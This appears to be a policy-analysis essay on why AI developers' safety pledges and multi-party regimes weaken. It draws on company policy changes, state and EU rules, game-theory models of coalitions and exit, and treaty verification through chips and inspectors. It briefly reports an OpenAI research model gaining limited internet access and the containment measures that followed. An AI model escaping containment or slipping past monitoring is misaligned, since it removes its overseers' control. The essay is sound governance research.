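| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards, under several conditions |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Others are level with it or ahead | Continue without the delay it promises when it leads |

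Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that its own safeguards would make only a small difference if someone else was already creating a serious risk. On this reasoning, its contribution would not be pivotal.

These clauses make a regime less stable because a rival that drops its safeguards both raises the failure probability p and releases everyone else from part of their contribution. Companies then restrain themselves less as the danger grows, the reverse of what the 2023 policy required. This can happen without any company leaving, because each would still be following its published policy.

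How far restraint falls depends on the wording. As an invented example, let three developers have safeguards that score 10 out of 10, and let one of them drop to 4:

| Rule that the other two follow | Lowest score each may choose |
|---|---|
| Keep to its own standard whatever others do | 10 |
| Stay one point above the weakest rival | 5 |
| Match the strongest rival | 10, unless both relax together |

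OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is closest to the middle row. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release happened, relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it says publicly that it is doing so. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions do guard against a hasty reaction, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could also remain more protective while keeping few of its own.

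How much risk a second developer adds by relaxing its safety commitments depends on whether danger comes only from the most advanced firm, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or from every lab, as in Gan's. A developer can sincerely believe it adds little risk and still be wrong, especially if two or three others are reasoning the same way.

A rival clause could also work as a deterrent, like the breach triggers in the repeated games. It would deter a company from cutting its safeguards only if the company expected the others to cut theirs too and disliked that result. The published clauses leave too much discretion for anyone to be sure that the others would follow, and a company that cares mostly about market share may not mind if they do.

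### Anthropic's change of February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. According to *Time*, the new policy committed the company to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

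The condition about leading makes some sense. If danger comes mainly from the most advanced system, a delay by the leader lowers the risk, while a delay by a company in third place mostly loses it customers. But it isn't always clear who is ahead, since the strongest models may be unreleased. Two companies that each believed the other was ahead could both carry on without breaking a promise of this kind.

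Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new system allows more flexible responses, and a board member wrote that the company would no longer be binding itself in advance. Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently voiced a similar worry that no single company could slow down without regulation.

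The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought the change broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. That conclusion probably goes too far, given what Anthropic did later in the year. The critics have a stronger point about the effect on other developers. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know what its rivals will do when holding back becomes harder, and in February it learned that Anthropic, one of the most cautious, would reconsider.

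### Whether anyone would notice a weaker policy

Anthropic announced that change in a blog post, but smaller revisions can attract much less attention. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting a model against theft so that it no longer covered some threats from insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model to which the standard applied. The revision was public, but only people who read the new version or its changelog would have seen it.

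The policies also change often. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that moves this fast, but rivals, journalists and regulators then find it harder to tell whether a change fixes a mistake or weakens a commitment.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

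This makes it riskier for a developer to weaken its safety commitments secretly, but the developer can still lawfully weaken them in the open. If it wants to do so because a rival has, it can give that as its written justification. The fine is tiny for companies that spend billions on computing, so the law's main effect is probably to inform others. Much depends on how California implements the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

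### Signing part of the European code

The European Union has something closer to a shared regime with a published list of members. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, the law the code helps companies follow. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

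A company that refuses the code must still comply with the AI Act. Meta must meet the law's requirements for any general-purpose models it offers in the EU, and xAI must still meet the requirements covered by the chapters it left out, but both have to show in their own way that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that stays out therefore loses a simple way of proving compliance and perhaps some goodwill with the regulator.

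This outside option is very different from those in the models. A company that gives up the voluntary layer is still bound by a legal minimum, so its refusal does limited damage to everyone else. The refusal is also easy to notice, because the Commission publishes which companies have signed and which chapters they signed.

xAI's choice is interesting because it kept the safety chapter and objected to the rest. A regime that bundles safety with unrelated demands may lose members over the unrelated part. Meta, for its part, signed the White House Accord 14 months after refusing the European code. Relations with the president may explain much of that, but the Accord also asks for less and has no law behind it.

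### When danger led to more restraint

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its work for safety reasons. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

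OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed afterwards. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

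These pauses fit the old kind of trigger, in which a company sees a danger and slows down. They also involved little sacrifice compared with what a safety regime might require. In Gan's baseline, a lab that delays alone for a month loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff. At that rate, the 11 days in September would have reduced OpenAI's expected payoff by about 1%, and probably less, because much of the company carried on working. The danger was inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company could fix the problem without outside help and knew roughly when it could resume. A company that stopped because of what its rivals were building would not know when it could resume.

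Developers can also choose to reduce the commercial pressure they face. Basu reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training and held back the general release of new models, nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause. So a company may show restraint without having promised to. But other developers can't base their plans on such restraint, because they don't know what would end it.

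### Amodei's conditions for a slower pace

Amodei proposes replacing this uncertainty with rules that apply to everyone, and his proposals grew stricter over the year. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airliners. Under its proposal, outside experts would have to test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter the release of a model that failed. Amodei thought tougher measures might become necessary if AI began to look more like nuclear material, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

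In October Anthropic confirmed that it had drafted an AI safety bill. The bill's central provision, as described in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei shifted intervention from a model's release to its training. Under his plan, the government could block risky training runs, evaluators would work inside the labs, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

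Most of the plan depends on other developers having to do the same. That makes it a common rule in Gan's sense, and a lab can justify delay much more easily under a common rule than when it acts alone. A law of this kind would also remove much of the excuse that the rival clauses provide, because no American competitor could lawfully go ahead with weaker safeguards. Developers in other countries still could, and a company that wanted to relax its own safeguards would presumably point to them.

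### The objection that such rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape its rules for their own benefit. Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that a regulated company tends to set a standard it can meet. The effect will depend mostly on the definitions, the burden of proof and who may bring a case, and Anthropic had not published the full draft when Neely wrote. Smaller labs had a related complaint about the private framework of August 2026, because the government had met the largest developers to agree on it.

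Two worries about these rules call for different remedies. One is that the rules will be too weak to restrain the companies that wrote them. A threshold of 50 deaths and an imminent danger might well make them too weak, because a court would rarely have grounds to act. The other worry is that compliance will cost every company about the same and so burden newcomers most. Outside testing and resident evaluators could create that burden even if they never stopped a release. Amodei's threshold of computing power would exempt small developers, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

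Protecting incumbents would also make a regime more stable if membership brought a commercial advantage, because members would lose that advantage by leaving. But members would then have a reason to defend rules that keep competitors out, whether or not those rules make anyone safer, and excluded companies would have a strong reason to develop AI outside the regime.

### Which of these count as leaving

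| Case | What happened | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and the EU code, 2025 | Refused to sign | Refusal to join |
| xAI and the EU code, 2025 | Signed one chapter of three | Partial refusal |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 | Made some safeguards depend on rivals | Advance permission to weaken |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed a security standard shortly before it applied | Quiet weakening |
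| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause | Open weakening of its own policy |
| OpenAI, August to October 2026 | Paused some training, then resumed | Temporary restraint |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delayed pre-training and releases | Temporary restraint |

None of these is an open exit from a shared regime, and no developer is publicly known to have left one because collective failure looked likely. Anthropic's decision in February to drop a pledge comes closest, because its stated reason was that others would not hold back. But the pledge was Anthropic's own, not part of a shared regime, and the company signed the Accord seven months later.

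The decision is in tension with a promise that Anthropic and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. Anthropic presented the February change as a revision of its own policy, not as a withdrawal from the Seoul commitments. Since each company sets its own thresholds, it can loosen what it promised in Seoul without withdrawing.

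This may be why no developer has openly left. A developer that no longer trusts the others can rewrite its own policy, which frees it almost as much as leaving would and attracts much less blame. The lack of departures is therefore poor evidence that developers expect these regimes to succeed.

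## Withdrawal rules and alternatives to leaving

An agreement that bound several developers would need rules for leaving, unlike a company's own policy. Developers may refuse to join if they can never leave, but if leaving is too easy, the others can't rely on the agreement. Economists faced the same problem with environmental treaties and developed a test of which agreements can last.

### A test for agreements that nobody can enforce

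Barrett (1994) studied environmental treaties between countries that no outside authority can force to comply. Such a treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In an invented example with six developers, each developer that practises restraint loses 20 units of payoff, but all six, including itself, gain 7. No developer would practise restraint alone, because it would be giving up 20 to get 7. If two did, each would get 14, which is still less than 20. If three did, each would get 21, a net gain of 1, so a coalition practises restraint only if it has at least three members.

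A coalition of three passes the test. If one member left, the other two would stop cooperating, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider gets 21 by staying out and would get only 8 (28 − 20) by joining. A coalition of four fails because each member gets 8 but could leave and get 21 while the other three kept cooperating. Coalitions of five and six fail for the same reason.

The result depends on how much each developer's restraint is worth to the others:

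| Value of one developer's restraint to each of the six | Size of the stable coalition | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Each developer's gain if all six held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 | 1 | No outsiders | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 22 | 46 |

All developers join only in the first row, where the agreement is worth little. When restraint is more valuable, a smaller group is willing to provide it, so more developers can stay out and still benefit.

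Barrett also concluded, from two models, that self-enforcing treaties do little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource. In one model, a repeated game, countries can punish free riders, but not with any punishment that they would all prefer to call off when the time came. This rules out many of the harshest threats, such as a permanent return to racing when everyone would be better off resuming cooperation.

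In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. Having only a handful of frontier developers therefore helps less than it seems to. Even three would be too many in the case shown in the last row of the table.

### Making every member necessary

A minimum-participation clause stops an agreement from taking effect until enough parties have joined. Suppose the six developers in the middle row agree that the rules will bind nobody unless all six sign. Any developer that refuses would then cancel the whole agreement and get 0 instead of 22, so all six should sign.

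However, the others may not stick to the clause. If one developer refuses, the remaining five can still gain 15 each by going ahead without it, so they have a strong reason to waive the minimum. The developer that refused would then gain 35, so it will refuse if it expects the others to waive the minimum. A minimum of three avoids this problem, since two members would not go ahead anyway, but it achieves no more than the coalition that would have formed without a minimum. A high minimum works only if the members can bind themselves to it, perhaps through national laws that take effect only once the other countries have passed theirs.

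Even then, some may refuse, as some of McEvoy's students did when six of ten had to join.

Most clauses that require a minimum number of members apply only when an agreement starts. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership later falls below the number needed for it to enter into force, unless its text says otherwise. For each member's participation to remain essential, a safety agreement would have to end when any member left.

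The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, had a rule of this kind. After an initial period, any signatory could end the treaty with two years' notice (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits expired for everyone at the end of 1936. The rule gave each country a reason to think hard before leaving, but it also meant that one country's decision to leave released all the others.

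At the other extreme, the draft AI treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would enter into force 60 days after the second country ratified it. This would get it started quickly, but no further country's ratification would decide whether it took effect.

Conditional promises can replace a fixed minimum. Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, had 315 students play in groups of three for 30 rounds. Each round, a player either kept 12 points or put them in a common account. A contribution from the "small" player gave all three players 4 points each, one from the "medium" player gave 6, and one from the "large" player gave 8, so each player got 18 if everyone contributed. In one version, players could also offer to contribute only if someone else did.

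Such an offer protects a player from contributing alone, but it doesn't make all three players' contributions necessary. If the small player stays out while the others contribute, it ends up with 26. The theory therefore predicts the same problem Barrett describes, with at most two players contributing.

In the "club" version, anyone who made a conditional offer also had to fine those who stayed out. The fines were largest for the small player, because trade sanctions hurt small countries most:

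| Player | Payoff if all three join the club | Payoff from staying out, before fines | Fines from the other two | Payoff from staying out, after fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| Medium | 18 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Large | 18 | 22 | 4 | 18 |

The large player does just as well outside the club as inside it. If sanctions on AI developers worked similarly, they would keep small companies in an agreement but do little to keep the market leader. In the experiment, the club raised cooperation above the level in a plain voluntary game, but it did not raise total earnings. Club members spent points on fining, and players who had been fined could retaliate.

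### What treaties say about leaving

States usually insist on being able to leave an agreement. Finke expects this to be especially true for AI, because a government's view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. States are also more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

The standard clause in arms control lets a country leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country judges this for itself, and then has to give notice:

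| Treaty | Notice | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | None |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months, and no exit during an armed conflict | None |

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still treats North Korea as a violator. North Korea nevertheless tested a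 nuclear weapon in 2006.

A member can use its years in a treaty to build up what it needs outside it, then leave with a few months' notice. An AI developer could do the same with computing power, staff and the safety research that other members shared. But a treaty with an exit clause can still keep nearly all its members. About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only one has tried to leave in more than half a century.

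Published proposals for AI treaties copy the standard clause but disagree about the notice:

| Proposal | Notice | Further terms |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 6 months | The leaver states its reasons |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The leaver helps to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI |
| Finke | 4 months | No withdrawal clause at all if no outsider could build frontier AI |

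Finke based the four months on how fast an outsider could catch up. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If members had to wait much longer before they were free to respond, a country outside the treaty could catch up with them. Finke's argument is made from the leaver's point of view. For the countries that stay, a leaver may be a more urgent threat than an outsider. It may already have its data centres, so four months could be all the time they have to prepare.

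*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives priority to the safety of the countries that stay. It allows members to act against any country that is about to build superintelligence, whether or not that country belongs to the agreement. Members could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the country's data centres. A country that left would escape its duties as a member but would still face the ban on building superintelligence.

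This solves much of the problem of harmful exit if the members would carry out the threat. It also makes the loss from leaving, m, so large that a country wanting to build such a system would have little reason to announce it.

The Vienna Convention generally forbids withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause, but a country can sometimes leave by invoking a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify.

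Members can also plan to relax the rules together, which gives a dissatisfied country a reason to wait rather than leave. Finke proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out when AI development could safely speed up. If the members can't agree on the organisation's conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. However, developers who expect the limits to end on a fixed date can spend the final months preparing to race.

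All these treaties bind governments. A developer in a member country could not withdraw by itself, and would have to persuade its government to leave or to stop enforcing the rules. That makes it much harder for a developer to leave hastily for commercial reasons. But when a government leaves, it frees all its developers at once, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

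### Rewarding what members do after they join

An easy exit can fill an agreement with members who never intend to comply. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated a population of 100 players who meet in pairs. Before each game, both decide whether to accept a commitment, which takes effect only if both accept and then costs each of them a small amount. They then cooperate, defect or leave:

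| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | Exit payoff |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | Exit payoff |
| Leave | Exit payoff | Exit payoff | Exit payoff |

The exit payoff lies between 0 and 1. Over time, players tend to copy those who earn more.

The freedom to leave made players slightly more willing to accept the commitment, except when the payoff for leaving was so high that the game itself was unattractive. But it did not make them cooperate. Once the commitment reduced their payoffs even a little, cooperation fell almost to zero, and most players left instead. A long list of signatories would therefore be poor evidence that a safety agreement was working.

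Song and Han then added a reward for members who kept their commitment. Under a strict rule, only those who cooperated received it, while a flexible rule also included those who left without defecting. Under the strict rule with an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a population of mostly defectors into one of mostly cooperators.

The strict rule works better because it rewards cooperating but not leaving. If a committed player thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating earns 0 on average before any reward, and leaving earns the exit payoff. With a strict reward of 0.75, cooperating is better unless the exit payoff is above 0.75. A flexible reward adds 0.75 to both choices, so leaving is better whenever the exit payoff is above 0. In the simulations, a higher exit payoff produced more players who signed up, collected the reward and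 left.

When the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule gave the population higher total payoffs than the strict rule over a wide range of exit payoffs, because more players chose to leave when it was profitable. A higher cost of commitment shifted the advantage back towards the strict rule, but if that cost was high enough, the population could end up with a net loss even when most players cooperated.

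The case for flexible withdrawal rules is weaker for AI than in the model, where leaving ends the game and causes no further harm. A developer that leaves and then races puts everyone in more danger, so its private gain should not count as a benefit of the rule. The case is stronger for a developer that stops building frontier systems. A regime could reward compliance and verified halts, but give nothing to members that only sign. The rewards might be government contracts, access to shared safety research, or some protection from lawsuits.

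### Contributing more as the risk rises

A developer that sees the risk rising can do more for safety instead of leaving. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models players who do this. Groups of six need three contributors, and each contributor gives up a tenth of their endowment. The failure probability p varies from game to game, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Some players always contribute and some never do. Adaptive players pay a fee to learn p, and contribute if it is at least as high as their tolerance.

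The level of tolerance matters a great deal. If all six members are adaptive and share the same tolerance t, they all contribute when p is at least t, and nobody does when it is lower. The chance of disaster in an average game is then t²/2:

| Tolerance | Games in which adaptive players contribute | Chance of disaster if all six are adaptive | Cooperation in the simulations, compared with having no adaptive players |
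|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 2% | Higher |
| 0.6 | 40% | 18% | Lower |
| 0.8 | 20% | 32% | Lower |

The third column is calculated from the model's rules, and the last column shows Zhou and colleagues' findings. Players who wait until the risk is high before they act can therefore leave a population worse off than if nobody had watched the risk.

The tolerance that spreads best differs from the most useful one. Adaptive players were most likely to take over the population at a tolerance of about 0.5, and only if the fee for learning the risk was low. For most combinations of tolerance and fee, their chance of taking over was below the one in three expected from luck alone. Developers left to copy whichever policy was doing well might therefore settle on one that makes them react too late. A regime could avoid this by fixing a low trigger in advance and paying for risk assessments jointly.

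Adaptive players also observe p without error, whereas developers might disagree about the risk for months, and those that saw less danger would hold back while the others contributed. The model also draws a new p for each game, regardless of what happened in the last one. In AI, the capabilities that create the danger remain, so contributing late may not undo the effect of waiting.

Even so, this is a much better use of a risk trigger than exit, because an exit trigger at 0.2 would remove contributions in exactly the games where these players make them.

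### Shared protection that needs a quorum

Members could also pay for a second line of defence that works even if some developers ignore the rules, perhaps a joint system for detecting and containing dangerous models. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* analyses groups of five in which free riders create the danger. One free rider makes a disaster 75% likely, and two make it 94% likely. A disaster reduces every member's payoff by 4.

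Ordinary contributors pay 1 into a common project. Protectors pay the same plus another 0.4, whether or not the protection ends up working. If the group has enough protectors to form a quorum, the protection removes a fixed share of the risk for everyone, free riders included. Choosing to be a protector is therefore worthwhile only if

4 × effectiveness × (chance of completing the quorum, weighted by the risk) > 0.4.

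If protectors are rare, one more will seldom complete a quorum. If they are very common, the quorum is usually met already and little danger remains. The incentive to become a protector is strongest in between, so protection can last once it exists but cannot grow from a single protector. Making protection more effective does not help it get started, because one protector cannot activate it.

For the costs above, the protection has to be fairly effective before a stable mix of protectors and free riders can exist:

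| Protectors needed in a group of five | Minimum effectiveness | Share of protectors in the population at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 79% |
| 4 | 83% | 95% |

A larger quorum requires better protection but leaves fewer free riders. Some free riders always remain, because protection has no value in a group without danger.

The protection can also leave considerable risk. With a quorum of two and an effectiveness of 90%, about half the population are protectors and half are free riders. A random group of five still has a 26% chance of disaster, mostly because some groups have fewer than two protectors. Universal free-riding also remains stable, so a population that starts with too few protectors can end up with none.

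A minimum-participation clause could help start such a scheme. If each developer's payment were due only once enough others had pledged, the first to pledge would not risk paying for a system that never worked. Six developers who can negotiate should find this easier than the model's players, who meet at random and cannot make promises. The scheme would also lose little if a non-paying member left. But it would not protect anyone from a danger it could not detect or contain.

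### Exit penalties and hidden breaches

A heavy exit penalty may lead a developer to stay and cheat instead of leaving. Suppose that a developer caught secretly breaking the rules loses 30, and that inspectors catch 40% of secret breaches. The average loss from cheating is then 12. If the exit penalty is 8, a developer that no longer wants to comply will leave openly, and the others can respond. If the exit penalty is above 12, that developer will do better by staying and cheating in secret.

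Such a penalty can also attract the wrong members. Suppose that membership is worth 4 to a developer in four cases out of five. In the fifth, circumstances change so much that continuing to comply would cost it 25. Before counting the bad case, the developer expects to gain 3.2 by joining:

| Cost of open exit | Expected cost of the bad case to an honest developer | Expected cost to one willing to cheat | Who joins |
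|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Both |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.4 | Only the one willing to cheat |

The honest developer does not join the agreement, because it would leave openly and incur the full penalty. The other developer expects to avoid the penalty.

Better verification eases both problems. If inspectors caught 80% of secret breaches, the expected penalty for cheating would be 24, and members could raise the exit penalty to that level without driving anyone to cheat. But the honest developer would still refuse to join if the exit penalty were above 16, which limits how far better verification can justify raising it.

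Verification also has to be fast. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on security devices for AI chips, calculated when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Complying is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth v, losing it is worth 0, and the race ends in catastrophe for both with probability p. If the first to break the agreement would win a race that avoided catastrophe with probability s, complying is better when

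v(1 − p)s < 1.

If winning is worth v = 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is p = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as s, the chance that a country that breaks it will win the race, is below 0.74. If v is 2, the limit drops to 0.56. Quick detection lowers s because the other side can start racing before it has fallen far behind. A country that already leads may not want to join at all. With an 80% chance of winning and v = 1.5, it would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make joining more attractive.

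These limits are probably too generous. In the model, losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, but most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a disaster that ruined both. That makes racing more tempting than the formula implies.

Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report how they are used with chips that also block forbidden work. If the chips only report, a country that abandons the agreement can immediately turn all its computing power to racing, and so can everyone else. Chips that enforce the rules prevent this unless someone finds a way around the restrictions. Anyone who did would gain a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

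Enforcement through chips also creates a new exit threat. If the chips need regular updates that every major power must approve, one country can shut down the whole industry by withholding its approval. It would gain even more if it had first secretly freed its own chips from the update requirement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips without a current update could fall back on basic rules that allow ordinary use but not frontier development, although they expect this to be hard to build.

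The draft by Scher and colleagues relies more on inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers, and both countries would keep gathering their own intelligence.

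Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Research is much easier to conceal, since a few people with ordinary computers might find a more efficient way to train a model. Members could therefore set a fairly heavy penalty for openly abandoning limits on data centres. For limits on research, they would do better to keep the penalty light, so that a country that wanted to resume the research would have less reason to do it in secret.
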